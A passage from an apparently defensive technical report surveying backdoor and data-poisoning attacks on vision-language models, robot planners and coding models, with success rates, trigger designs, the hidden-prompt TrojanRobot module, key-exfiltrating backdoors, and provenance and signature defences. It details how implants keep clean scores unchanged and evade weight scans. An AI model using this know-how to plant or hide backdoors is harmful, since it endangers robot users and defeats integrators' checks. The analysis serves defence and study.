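The small patch, the trigger most like an object on a table, mostly failed. Even the 17.1% figure overstates its effect, because that LLaVA model made the substitution in 11.2% of cases without any trigger. When the patch and the text appeared together, the effect came almost entirely from the text. In LLaVA, the text alone caused the substitution 74.2% of the time, and the patch alone never did.

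Small patches worked better with more tampered data. With 5% of the data tampered with, the patch caused LLaVA to substitute concepts in 64.8% of cases and to misread the whole scene in 59.5%, even though training had left the part of the model that processes images unchanged. When training changed that part too, the figures rose to 77.1% and 98.4%. Raj and Arora saw a similar pattern in their detector, where the misclassification rate on the vehicle pictures was 8% with prompts on the text side alone, 64% with prompts on the image side alone, and 79% with both. So a visual trigger seems to need an attacker who can change how the model processes images. A publisher or a contractor can do that, but a contributor of data depends on the buyer's training to do it.

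On clean inputs in *BackdoorVLM*, LLaVA scored 76.7 for answering questions about images before fine-tuning. It scored 75.2 after training with either the inserted-text trigger, which worked, or the small patch, which hardly worked. The 1.5-point drop probably comes from the fine-tuning itself, and an integrator could not use it to tell the two models apart.

Text triggers have their own weakness in a robot, because much of the text that a constraint extractor sends to its model is the integrator's fixed template. A trigger in the template would always be active, so ordinary tests would expose it. The trigger would therefore have to be in text that varies, which could be the object names or scene description in Brunke and colleagues' system, or the task instruction in AEGIS.

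In *Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) attacked DriveVLM, a model that answers questions about a car's surroundings from six camera images. They tampered with 2.5% to 10% of its training data, using an image generator to add graffiti to walls in the photographs and asking the question in Chinese instead of English. When both the graffiti and the Chinese question were present, the smaller version of the model gave an answer fixed in advance 86.7% of the time, averaged over the three levels of tampering, and the larger version 90%.

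The separate tests suggest that graffiti is a weaker trigger than these averages imply. Graffiti alone worked in 30% of cases on the smaller model and 11.7% on the larger. The Chinese question alone worked in 85% and 95%, so adding graffiti made the attack slightly less effective on the larger model. Every success rate for a single setting is a multiple of five, which would fit a test on as few as 20 triggered examples, so small differences may be noise. The tests did not use graffiti painted on a real wall. They also did not show a particular class of object vanishing from the answers, because they measured whether the fixed output appeared.

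Wang and colleagues' backdoor appears to have barely changed the model's performance on clean inputs, which is all an attacker needs. They report that it improved performance, but the results were mixed. For the smaller model at the highest level of tampering, one measure of word overlap with the reference answers rose from 62.0 to 65.5, while CIDEr fell from 3.20 to 3.07 and ROUGE-L fell from 72.0 to 70.1.

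### Segmentation models

A segmentation model labels every pixel, and it can fail in the same two ways as a detector. It can label the laptop's pixels as part of the table or as another, harmless object. Lan, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Influencer Backdoor Attack on Semantic Segmentation*, used tampered training data to build a backdoor whose trigger lies outside the objects it affects. When a small picture appeared on a wall in a street scene, the model mislabelled the pixels of the cars but labelled the rest correctly. This is possible because segmentation models use a pixel's surroundings to label it.

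The result applies most directly to Feng and colleagues' robot, which looks for tables using a segmentation model that takes object names as input. Segment Anything doesn't assign names, so a backdoor in it would have to suppress the laptop's outline or merge it with that of the object next to it.

### Why the average score stays the same

Clean scores changed little in most of these experiments, and simple arithmetic shows that a backdoor limited to one class would be hard to see even in a benchmark that happened to include the trigger. Suppose a detector knows 80 classes and has an average precision of 70 on each. An implant hides every laptop whenever a certain mug is in view, and the mug appears in 1 test image in 1,000. The precision for laptops then falls by about 0.1%, from 70 to 69.93. The benchmark reports the mean over all classes, which falls by

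0.07 ÷ 80 ≈ 0.0009 points

Even if the mug were in every picture, the mean would fall only from 70 to about 69.1. In Raj and Arora's experiments on vehicles, the backdoored model's clean score varied by about as much between training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

The tester would also quite likely never see the failure. COCO's validation set has about 5,000 images, so if one in 1,000 contained the mug, there would be five images with it. If laptops appear in 4% of images, independently of the mug, the expected number of images with both is 0.2, and there is an 82% chance that there are none. In practice, a public benchmark is even less likely to reveal the failure, because an attacker who picks a particular mug can be fairly sure that no public dataset contains it.

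An implant that hid all 80 classes would lower the mean by 0.07 points in the same example, which is still too small to notice. The backdoor therefore stays hidden mainly because its trigger is rare. Limiting the payload to one class also helps the attacker, because somebody who looks at the one picture with the mug in it will see correct boxes around the chair, the bottle and the keyboard, and may well not notice that the laptop has no box.

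### From photographs to a robot's map

Nearly all of the success rates above are measured per object, image or question in a dataset, which may not match how a robot uses its images. AEGIS takes a single picture, so a per-picture rate applies to it fairly directly. Brunke and colleagues' arm builds its map from 50 to 200 pictures. Suppose it takes 50, and one sighting is enough to keep the laptop on the map. A backdoor that hides the laptop in 90% of pictures, independently each time, would then keep it off the map in only 0.5% of runs. At 99.4%, the highest disappearance rate in Liu and colleagues' tests when averaged over positions, it would do so in 74% of runs. Real errors are not independent and the real software merges masks in a more complicated way, so this calculation only illustrates how strongly the outcome can depend on the last few percentage points.

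The researchers also chose the trigger, its size and the class to attack, and then measured how often the attack worked with the trigger in place. These success rates don't measure how often the trigger would come into view at a customer's site, or how often a hazard would be there at the same time. They may be too high for a mug under workshop lighting, or too low for an attacker who knows the customer's camera and can practise on the same model. None of these studies connected its model to a safety filter or a moving arm, so they measured missing boxes and wrong names but not physical outcomes such as spilled water.

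## Laboratory attacks on complete robots

A missing box or a wrong name does harm only if it changes what a robot does. Several teams have tested backdoored models in real or simulated robots. In some experiments, the backdoored model passes object names to other software, much as a constraint extractor does. In others, it plans the task or controls the motors directly.

### A tampered module between the planner and the camera

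In *Robot Collapse*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) present TrojanRobot, the attack that comes closest to constraint extraction. Their main robot is a UR3e, a six-joint arm with a camera. GPT-4-turbo, a language model, breaks the user's instruction into steps and gives a perception model the list of objects to find. The perception model returns their positions, and the arm grasps, moves and places the objects.

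The attacker adds a module between these two models. It receives the camera image and the list of object names, and passes the list on unchanged unless the trigger is in the image. If the trigger is there, the module substitutes a different list, and the perception model, which nobody has tampered with, accurately locates the objects on that list instead of the right ones. The attacker needs only a contract to supply part of the robot's software, not access to the customer's own models or their training data.

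Wang and colleagues built the module in two ways. In the simpler version, they fine-tuned moondream2, a small open-weight VLM, to move the last name on the list to the front when a yellow CD is in view. If the list has two names, this reverses their order, so a robot told to put the block on the car would put the car on the block.

In the stronger version, the module sends the image and the list to an unaltered large general-purpose VLM, such as GPT-4o, along with a hidden system prompt (standing instructions sent with every request). The prompt describes the trigger and how the VLM should change the list when the trigger is in view. Wang and colleagues tested three payloads. A blue block made the module swap the objects, a textured pen made it replace every name with the first one so that nothing moved, and a yellow CD made it insert an object of the attacker's choice.

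The implant is text in the module's software, so an integrator who scanned this VLM's weights would find nothing. The weights are the same ones that every other customer uses, and if the model were commercial, the integrator could not scan them at all. Anyone who read the module's software would see the implant. Recording the object names entering and leaving the module could also expose it, but only once the trigger had appeared.

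Wang and colleagues ran 18 everyday tasks with each of four perception models: OWLv2 (an open-vocabulary detector), MiniGPT-v2 (an open-weight VLM) and two versions of Qwen-VL-Max (a commercial VLM). The percentages are averages over three runs on the real arm.

| Implant | Normal tasks completed, no trigger | Payload carried out, trigger in view | Range across the four perception models |
|---|---|---|---|
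| None | 59% | – | – |
| Fine-tuned model, swap | 53% | 17% | 9–24% |
| Hidden prompt, swap | 50% | 35% | 17–50% |
| Hidden prompt, nothing moves | 59% | 56% | 33–74% |
| Hidden prompt, attacker's object | 59% | 44% | 0–83% |

These attack rates partly reflect how well the robot performs ordinary tasks. Without an implant, it completed 89% and 80% of its tasks with the two Qwen models but only 35% with OWLv2 and 31% with MiniGPT-v2. A payload that requires the arm to pick up the wrong object fails whenever the arm can't find or grasp that object. The payload with the highest average success rate, in which nothing moves, requires the least skill. Dropping a safety constraint also requires no extra skill, since the robot just continues its normal work. The figures for the arm may therefore understate how often a similar implant could corrupt a list of hazards.

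The swap payload with the hidden prompt lowered normal performance from 59% to 50%, probably in part because GPT-4o sometimes mistook other blue things, such as a bin and an umbrella, for the blue block. Wang and colleagues consider the loss insignificant. A customer who had never used the robot without the module would have no baseline against which to notice the drop.

In simulated attacks on four published control programs, the hidden-prompt payloads had average success rates of 86%, 86% and 90%. The fine-tuned model's success rate ranged from 3% to 64% depending on the program. The lower rates on the real arm suggest that physical cameras and grippers make the attack much harder, although the tasks and perception models also differed.

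### The trigger through different cameras

Wang and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned model by itself, scoring the list it returned instead of the arm's movements. They used images and instructions that were not in its training data.

| Camera | Correct list, no trigger | Payload, trigger in view |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 15, used for the training images | 98% | 38% |
| Camera on the UR3e | 100% | 32% |
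| Camera on a myCobot, a small desktop arm | 95% | 22% |

With the UR3e's camera, the model looked flawless in tests without the CD but produced the payload about a third of the time when the CD was present. If the arm then completes 59% of the listed actions, the payload should appear in about 19% of runs, close to the measured 17%.

The viewing angle mattered more than the camera. The payload rate was 42% when the camera was nearly parallel to the plane of the objects and 43% at 15 to 30 degrees. It then fell to 30%, 25% and finally 0% at 60 to 75 degrees, where the CD looked heavily distorted. At every angle, the list was correct in all images without the trigger. An integrator could therefore test the robot with the trigger object on the table, see nothing wrong, and later activate the implant by moving the camera.

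Degrading the image first did little to stop the attack. With compression, noise, blur or elastic distortion, the fine-tuned model produced the payload on 33% to 37% of triggered images, compared with 31% without treatment. The hidden-prompt module's rate was 72% to 78% for two of its payloads and 91% to 100% for the third. Retraining the small model on clean data lowered its rate to 27%, and pruning it (removing some of its internal connections) lowered it to 26%. Wang and colleagues count this as a defensive effect, but most of the percentages would fit a test on only 18 images, in which a single image changes the rate by five or six points.

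### A knife or a vase as the trigger

A fixed arm sees a trigger from a limited range of angles, while a household robot moves around and may see it from any angle. *BEAT* (Zhan, Ha and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of these changing viewpoints in two household simulators. At each step, a single VLM receives the current camera image, the user's instruction and a record of earlier steps, and chooses an action such as picking up an object.

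In the first simulator, VAB-OmniGibson, the trigger was a kitchen knife, and the payload was to put it on the sofa. In the second, EB-ALFRED, the trigger was a vase, and the payload was to drop it on the floor. The attacker publishes the altered model as an ordinary fine-tuned version, and users download it because it does well on standard tasks. Zhan and colleagues tested each model in 100 situations with the trigger and 100 without. A false activation means the model began to reason as if the trigger were there when it wasn't.

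| Model and trigger | Normal tasks, honestly fine-tuned | Normal tasks, backdoored | Payload completed | False activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B, knife | 17% | 18% | 77.9% | 0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, vase | 32% | 34% | 59.2% | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B, knife | 19% | 23% | 74.1% | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B, vase | 24% | 26% | 80.8% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, knife | 27% | 23% | 32.4% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o, vase | 36% | 14% | 55.8% | 19.5% |

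The backdoor did not reduce the normal performance of the two open-weight models, but all of these agents failed at most ordinary tasks. They were far better at the payload because it was always the same task. Nobody would deploy a robot that completes only a fifth of its tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work on a competent one.

The GPT-4o results come from a simpler version of the attack, because OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not support the full one. The simpler version set off the payload by mistake far more often than the full one. On InternVL3-8B with the vase, it did so in 81% of the situations without a trigger, which would soon expose the attacker. GPT-4o still completed the payload in a third to a half of the triggered cases. A closed model can therefore carry an implant if a contractor customises it through the provider's own service, and the integrator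 has no weights to inspect.

Zhan and colleagues also put knives in bathrooms, gardens, supermarkets, garages and hallways, where none had been during training. Across 27 tasks, the backdoor activated 92.3% of the time, counting every attack that started the payload, whether or not it was completed. The fine-tuned TrojanRobot model, by contrast, often missed its CD, but Zhan and colleagues' images came from a simulator. In the simulator with the vase, most failures occurred because the backdoor never activated, for instance when the vase was small or partly hidden.

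### Planners that react to a word or to rough ground

The trigger doesn't have to be visible. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) attacked a robot that sends its instructions to a language model on a central server and gets back a list of steps. They left the language model unchanged and put the backdoor in a soft prompt, a small set of learned numbers that adapts the shared model to one robot's work. As with Raj and Arora's attack, comparing the main model with its original would not reveal the backdoor.

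In a simulated kitchen, a request for coffee normally produces an ordinary plan, but adding the made-up word "herical" after the request produces a plan for the robot to find a knife, pick it up and cut the user's hand. Al Nahian and colleagues report a 100% attack success rate for this word. They planted as many as 20 trigger words in one soft prompt, partly because many detection methods search for a single trigger with an unusually strong effect.

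They also ran the attack on a real mobile robot. Popular Science describes a video in which the user asks the robot to cut an apple and adds the letters "CF". The robot puts the apple on a cutting board beside a plastic hand, picks up a plastic knife and cuts the hand. The same group designed PROTEA, a checker that reviews a plan one step at a time.

An attacker has to get the trigger word into the robot's instructions, which is harder than leaving an object on a table. A user is unlikely to say "herical" by accident, so the attacker must speak to the robot or alter the text before it reaches the planner. With a constraint extractor, an unusual product name on a label could serve as the trigger, but only if the software copies that name into its prompt.

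*STEPTRIGGER* (Zhang, Obidov and Yang, 2026) describes an attack on a simulated Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot whose planner is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL. The planner chooses the next place to walk to using a map, a text summary of the objects seen so far and a summary of the forces on the robot's feet. The trigger is the pattern of forces produced when the robot crosses a patch of small stones, so the attack needs no visual marker and no trigger words from the user. The payload is to walk towards a blue cylinder that stands for a person.

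Foot forces are noisy, and a bump against a wall can resemble a step on a stone. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the planner on three groups of 80 recorded situations:

| Situation | Correct behaviour for the attacker | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Normal walking | Ignore the cylinder | 79 of 80 (98.75%) |
| Irregular forces from other causes | Ignore the cylinder | 74 of 80 (92.5%) |
| Crossing the stones | Head for the cylinder | 61 of 80 (76.25%) |

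These figures are based on the planner's written answers. Zhang and colleagues also let the simulated robot walk, and in some runs it turned towards the cylinder after crossing the stones, but they did not measure how often. They argue that the rate for a whole crossing could exceed 76%, since the planner gets several chances to react. With two independent chances, it would be about 94%. By the same reasoning, if each bump had a 7.5% chance of setting off the payload by accident, a robot that bumped into things ten times would have a 54% chance of doing so.

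The test may also be easier than it looks, because the training set appears to include all 124 genuine crossings of the stones in the collection. It is unclear where the 80 supposedly unseen crossings came from.

Few constraint extractors receive foot-force data, so this trigger matters little for an arm at a workbench. But it widens the range of possible triggers to any signal that reaches the model. If an integrator adds a robot's joint positions or battery level to the prompt, an attacker could use those too.

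### Two industrial arms

*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. A visuomotor policy, which turns camera images directly into movements, controlled each arm. The two tasks were sorting screws by colour and collecting parts from a table. The triggers were ordinary workshop objects near the edge of the overhead camera's view. The payload made the arm drop an item while lifting it. Five altered demonstrations were enough to plant the backdoor.

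| Arm and task | Task completed, no trigger | Payload, trigger in view |
|---|---|---|
| FANUC, sorting | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| FANUC, collecting | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| xArm, sorting | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| xArm, collecting | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Zhang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that an everyday object can reliably set off a backdoor through a real camera. The trigger worked in 36 of 40 runs, but the camera and workspace stayed the same, which helps the attacker. The result in each row is imprecise, since nine successes in ten runs are compatible with a true rate as low as about 55%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the backdoor did not harm normal performance, but they give no results for an untampered policy.

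They then tried two defences on the sorting task. Retraining the policy on increasing amounts of clean data barely helped. The payload still occurred in three or four of five runs, and the robot never completed its task while the trigger was in view. The other defence edits the images while the robot runs. It separates the objects the task needs from the background, checks which parts of the background the policy pays attention to, and paints over anything suspicious. With this defence, the payload occurred in one of five runs and the task succeeded in all five. They don't explain how one run could count as both. On a small onboard computer, the defence reduced the cycles completed in ten minutes from 32 to 29.

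Painting over the background would be risky for constraint extraction. A laptop at the edge of the table is irrelevant to the task of carrying a cup of water, but the safety filter has to account for it. A defence that removed the laptop from the image would have the same effect as the backdoor.

### Models that control the robot directly

Many other attacks target vision-language-action models (VLAs). A survey by Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, lists seven that act during training, all of which corrupt the robot's policy rather than a source of constraints. In the simulated experiments of *BadVLA* (2025), OpenVLA completed 93% to 100% of its tasks without a trigger but at most 5% when a block of pixels, a red mug or a red stick was in view. That attack only makes the robot fail. In *AttackVLA*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to make three VLAs carry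 out a sequence of actions chosen by the attacker, using an object and a phrase together as the trigger. This worked in 75%, 52% and 48% of simulated cases on average, compared with about 98% for BadVLA's attack with a physical object. On a real Franka arm, AttackVLA's attack worked in 50% of trials. A safety filter behind a corrupted policy would still have its full list of hazards, so it could keep a hijacked arm out of the space above a laptop. It wouldn't prevent every harmful action, however. The filter by Brunke and colleagues doesn't control the gripper, so it wouldn't stop a policy from letting go of a cup.

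### From a hijacked task to a missing constraint

None of these experiments used a backdoored VLM to supply a safety filter's constraints. TrojanRobot tampers with a similar list, but it is a list of what to pick up, and no safety filter checks the arm's movements. Zhang and colleagues claim that their attack on industrial arms bypasses conventional safety filters, but they report no test with one. They reason that dropping a part breaks no limit on position, speed or force. That is plausible for this attack, but it doesn't involve a constraint missing from the filter.

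There is still good evidence that a wrong name can lead to a wrong movement. In TrojanRobot, uncompromised downstream software acted on the false names as if they were correct, and the VLM in AEGIS passes an obstacle's name to a detector in the same way. How often a trigger would corrupt that name in front of a real camera is unknown. The rates in the nearest comparison vary widely, with 22% to 38% for the fine-tuned TrojanRobot model and 78% to 100% for the hidden prompt.

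Removing a constraint is easier in one respect than the attacks in BEAT, because the model only has to recognise when to act and give one wrong answer, such as leaving a laptop off a list. The agents in BEAT had to find an object, pick it up and carry it somewhere, which took nine steps on average. In one variant, the agent recognised when to switch to the payload almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that counts both missed and false activations, but it completed the payload in only 58% of cases.

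Extra pictures make the attacker's job harder, as they do with detectors. At a payload rate of 38%, a second, independent picture would cut the share of missed hazards to 14%. A second picture from nearly the same angle would help much less, because the trigger would tend to work in both pictures or in neither.

Whether removing a rule leads to a violation also depends on the robot's route. At the violation rates Feng and colleagues measured without their spoken rules, a backdoor that removed the rules in 38% of runs would send the robot into no-go zones in about 29% of runs and beneath forbidden objects in about 8%. If the backdoor removed the rules in 78% of runs, the lower of the two hidden-prompt rates, those figures would be 58% and 16%. These figures are products of rates from unrelated robots and tasks, so they are not forecasts for any real installation.

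## What is known about tampered models in circulation, and what provenance checks cover

Researchers planted the backdoors in these attacks themselves, so their results don't show how likely it is that a model from a public hub already contains one. Reports about "malicious models" are weaker evidence than they seem, because the phrase can mean either program code hidden in a model file or weights trained to misbehave, and it can make a laboratory demonstration sound like an incident.

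### Malicious code in model files

Security firms can scan models for hidden code and count how many contain it. Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, cite a study by the security company JFrog that found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face, a popular public hub, or less than 0.04%.

Some model files can run commands as soon as a program opens them. Files in the widely used pickle format can do this, and attackers have hidden programs in them, as researchers at F5 Labs point out in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. The hidden code runs when the robot's computer loads the model, without a visual trigger such as a mug on the table. It can then do whatever that computer's permissions allow, which might include deleting a line from the hazard list.

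JFrog's count provides almost no information about backdoors in weights. Such a backdoor changes only the numbers in the file, so a scanner that looks for commands will not detect it. Converting the model to a format that stores only numbers removes hidden code but keeps the backdoor.

### Altered weights are cheap to make

*How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published by the security company ProjectDiscovery in October 2026, describes a backdoor added to the weights of a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight language model from Alibaba. The team used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor and spent less than $50. When they ran the altered model inside Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, it worked normally until a certain phrase appeared, then sent the project's passwords and keys to an outside server.

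The model produced the payload on all 50 test prompts that contained the trigger phrase and answered correctly on all 50 that did not. With only 50 prompts of each kind, the true rates could be as low as about 93%. The weights contained only a web address, and the program at that address did the damage. Whoever controls the address can therefore change the program months later without touching the model file.

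Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, needed only ten tampered training examples to make an open-weight model reliably write code that lets attackers run their own commands, according to Digital Trends. The work took about an hour and cost under $100. She found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones, but in an Anthropic experiment on models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, a fixed number of tampered documents worked about equally well at every size. Neither result suggests that an integrator gains any protection by choosing a bigger model.

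The method also works on different models. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes the same hidden behaviour in five open-weight models, each altered with one small fine-tune. It also discusses triggers that are concepts instead of fixed phrases. These are harder to train, but a defender can't find them by searching the text for a suspicious string. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates poisoned datasets and model checkpoints that hijack coding agents.

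These were all language models or coding agents. Backdooring a VLM to react to a mug may cost more than these prices suggest, since small visual triggers mostly failed in the *BackdoorVLM* tests when only 1% of the data was tampered with.

Robot builders also share data, and in one experiment three tampered recordings were enough to plant a backdoor. The researchers trained smolVLA, a small open vision-language-action model, on those three and 320 clean recordings of a real robot arm picking up and placing objects. When the instruction contained a trigger word, the arm froze in one position and never completed its task. Without the word, it succeeded about half the time, as it did when trained only on clean recordings. With just one tampered recording in the training set, the success rate with the trigger fell to 6.7%. The researchers trained the model on LeRobot, an open-source robotics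 platform whose users rely on one another's contributions.

When a backdoor freezes a robot arm, the effect is easy to notice and often fairly safe, unlike the omission of a hazard from the robot's safety constraints. The experiment is still relevant to constraint extraction, because an integrator who fine-tunes a VLM on community recordings of workshops and kitchens would also be trusting data from strangers.

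### Altered models that people already download

Edited copies of well-known models circulate in large numbers, mostly for reasons unrelated to backdoors. One popular edit, abliteration, removes a model's ability to refuse requests. A search for "abliterated" on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Orr (2026), in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb*, writes of millions of downloads, though he co-founded Alice, which sells AI safety services.

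This shows that many people run weights edited by strangers, a habit an attacker needs, but it doesn't show that any of those copies has a backdoor. A robot integrator has little use for an abliterated model but might well download a stranger's compressed version of a VLM because the original doesn't fit on the robot's computer.

At least one openly backdoored model has been posted on Hugging Face as a demonstration. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, by sshh12, describes making it through slight changes to the first layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and invites readers to look for the backdoor. A plot of the differences between a normal and a backdoored model showed nothing a person could interpret.

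### Harm traced to a backdoored model

Verma and Patel list four cases they describe as real-world threats. Three are the malicious code on Hugging Face, a fake software package that collected data from PyTorch users' computers in 2022, and prompt injections, in which an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions. The fourth, weaknesses in the online registries that store packaged software, is the only one that concerns backdoored models, and they name no victim or damage for it. ProjectDiscovery, Paxton-Fear, AISLE and sshh12 all made their own models instead of finding one in use. None of these publications describes a robot that injured anyone or damaged anything because of a backdoored model.

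Qwen3-Coder, a coding model that Alibaba released, is harder to classify. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code When Told It's for US* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the model systematically wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one. Code for a US defence contractor was 19% more likely to be hackable. If that is a relative increase, and 20% of the programs would otherwise have had a flaw, the share would rise to about 24%. Planted backdoors usually have a much stronger effect. A model might also pick up such a bias from its training data without anyone intending it, so nobody can tell from the behaviour alone whether somebody planted it. The cause matters less to a safety engineer than the fact that the code's quality depends on who it is for, which ordinary tests don't vary.

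A lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety. Banerjee, who writes about sabotage of AI systems, points out that the most successful operations are those nobody hears about, since victims don't like to publicise them and attackers have no reason to. With robots, even the victim may not know. If a robot broke a glass, for example, an investigator would probably blame an ordinary recognition error and never examine the model's weights.

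### Where the original signature stops applying

Even if backdoors are easy to plant and hard to see, an integrator can check where a model came from. The basic tool is a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit fingerprint for any file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a very different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.

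A hash on the download page offers little protection against an attacker who controls that page, because the attacker can replace the file and the hash together. A digital signature closes this gap. The publisher computes

signature = Sign(private key, hash of the file)

and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. If the check succeeds, somebody who held the private key signed exactly this file.

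A VLM rarely reaches a robot as exactly that file. The table follows one on its way from the publisher.

| Step | What happens to the files | Does the publisher's signature still match? |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy on another site | Nothing | Yes |
| Conversion to another format | Same numbers, different bytes | No |
| Fine-tune | Training changes many or all of the weights | No |
| Adapter | The base file stays the same, and a second file adds weights | Yes for the base file, which says nothing about the adapter |
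| Merge | Software combines an adapter or several models into one new file | No |
| Compression | Software rounds the weights | No |
| Installation on the robot | The integrator adds prompts, templates and program code | Only for files that the signature covers |

The adapter is the most misleading case because the model still passes the check. Grounding DINO's signature, for instance, would still have been valid after Raj and Arora's attack. Gong and colleagues count adapters and other trainable parts among a model's parameters, and an integrator verifying a model should do the same. A check of the weights would also miss the altered chat templates and TrojanRobot's extra module, as well as an implant in the architecture if the signature doesn't cover the code that comes with the weights.

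At the other steps the signature fails even if everybody is honest. Suppose that compression rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step s:

w′ = s · round(w ÷ s)

Rounding to the nearest 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1237 to 0.12. This changes almost every number in the file, and an integrator can't tell from the hash whether the file was rounded or sabotaged. But the integrator can download the signed original, apply the same rounding and compare the two files number by number. Some compression methods also adjust the weights using sample data, so the integrator would need the same data, software and settings to reproduce the file. It is usually simpler to download the original and compress it in-house.

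Fine-tuning is much harder to retrace. The integrator would have to repeat the training with the contractor's data, and small differences in hardware can change the result. Comparing the new weights with the old ones shows that they changed, but any fine-tuning changes them. Very small changes can also matter. Help Net Security describes BadEngram, an attack by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe on the built-in memory that some newer models use to recall what they have learned. In a controlled experiment, the attack altered about 0.02% of the parameters. A hash would detect the change, but only if the integrator has the hash of a trustworthy version.

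### What signatures and bills of materials establish

NVIDIA signs the models in its NIM packages so that customers can detect unauthorised modifications before using them. A valid signature does not rule out a backdoor that was already in the model when it was signed. The publisher may have planted the backdoor, or may have introduced it unknowingly, for example by training on a dataset like the one in *CBV*. Someone who steals the private key can also produce a valid signature for a tampered model.

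Verma and Patel write that publishers rarely sign models, that users rarely have to verify checksums, and that a signature doesn't always cover the weights or the other software a model needs. They work for Trend Micro, which sells protection against such attacks, but an integrator can easily check these claims for the models it plans to use.

SPDX is a standard format for bills of materials, which list the components in a product. Its AI section can record a model's name, version, authors, datasets, origin and software dependencies. Verma and Patel propose an extension that would add hashes of the weights, a history of every fine-tune and the results of tests for hidden triggers.

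Such a list is most useful after somebody discovers a problem. If a researcher finds an implant in a popular adapter, a firm with good records can, on the same day, identify every robot that uses it. The list would also help with suppliers of complete camera modules. But it is only the supplier's own statement. Hashes can prove that the installed files are the listed ones, but not that the supplier used the listed training data and nothing else.

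### The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance

On 16 October 2026, Scovetta announced a joint paper by Microsoft and NVIDIA for companies that run open-weight models (*Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*, 2026). Its central advice, as Help Net Security reports it, is to "establish provenance before behavior". The paper's reason for this order is that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." It advises companies to use signatures to confirm that the file they received is the one originally published, and to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk.

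A signature does not establish how a model behaves. Provenance checks still matter for a robot because a test result applies only to the version that engineers tested. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compression can weaken a model's built-in protections without affecting its task performance. An integrator should therefore run the safety tests on the final merged and compressed model and store its hash with the results. Any later change to the file makes those results out of date.

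The rest of the advice fits office software better than robots. The paper sorts risks into cybersecurity, data protection, content, human and AI interaction, and bias. Physical safety isn't one of these five categories, though some of the 30 narrower risk types may touch on it. The recommended controls include input filtering, output moderation and rate limits. A rate limit doesn't address a missing constraint, and a moderation filter that looks for harmful text would not flag a hazard list that omits a laptop. The advice to monitor the hubs for changes to a model applies better to robots. Microsoft and NVIDIA plan further papers on the systems built around a model.

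In December, NVIDIA published Model Risk Bench, a set of tools developed with Microsoft and other partners. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), it combines shared definitions of risk with evaluations and additional training. Such evaluations measure behaviour, so by the guidance's reasoning they can't establish where a model came from.

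### Open weights or a closed service

An integrator could avoid reposted copies by sending its images to a closed service, though companies disagree about whether closed models are safer. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. In the text on Microsoft's website, they argue that many independent teams can examine an open model and fix its weaknesses, while a closed one can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". CBS News reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as easier. Both sides have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and NVIDIA sells the chips that companies need to run open ones.

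The UK's AI Security Institute says in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that open models allow more transparency and more widespread testing by outsiders, but also carry risks that closed models don't. In Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*, Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation says that everyone can see an open model's vulnerabilities, which also allows people to fix them.

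Gilbert's point applies less well to backdoors than to ordinary software bugs. A programmer can recognise a bad line in open-source code, but nobody can spot a backdoor by reading a model's weights, as sshh12's plot showed. Most open-weight publishers also keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't check it for tampered examples. With open weights, an integrator can still compute hashes, compare versions and run researchers' scanners, but running a scanner doesn't guarantee finding a backdoor.

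A closed service makes it harder for an outsider to substitute an altered copy, since the customer sends its queries straight to the provider. But the customer has no file to verify and has to trust the provider completely. The provider could replace the model without the customer noticing, so the model that lists the hazards may not be the one that passed the acceptance test. The BEAT experiment with GPT-4o also showed that a contractor can plant a backdoor through the provider's own fine-tuning service.

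For a robot's safety constraints, the ability to freeze a tested version seems the more valuable of these properties. An integrator can get it by downloading an open-weight model from its original publisher, checking it against a signature and compressing it in-house. A stranger's compressed copy has the weaknesses of both options, because the integrator doesn't know who altered it or how.

### Who answers for corrupted safety software under EU rules

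Three EU laws and an international standard for industrial robots deal with the corruption of a machine's safety software. They place most of the responsibility on the firm that puts the finished machine on the market. This firm is often the integrator, which generally counts as the manufacturer if it assembles a robot cell and supplies it under its own name.

| Rule | Main requirement here | Who answers | From when |
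|---|---|---|---|
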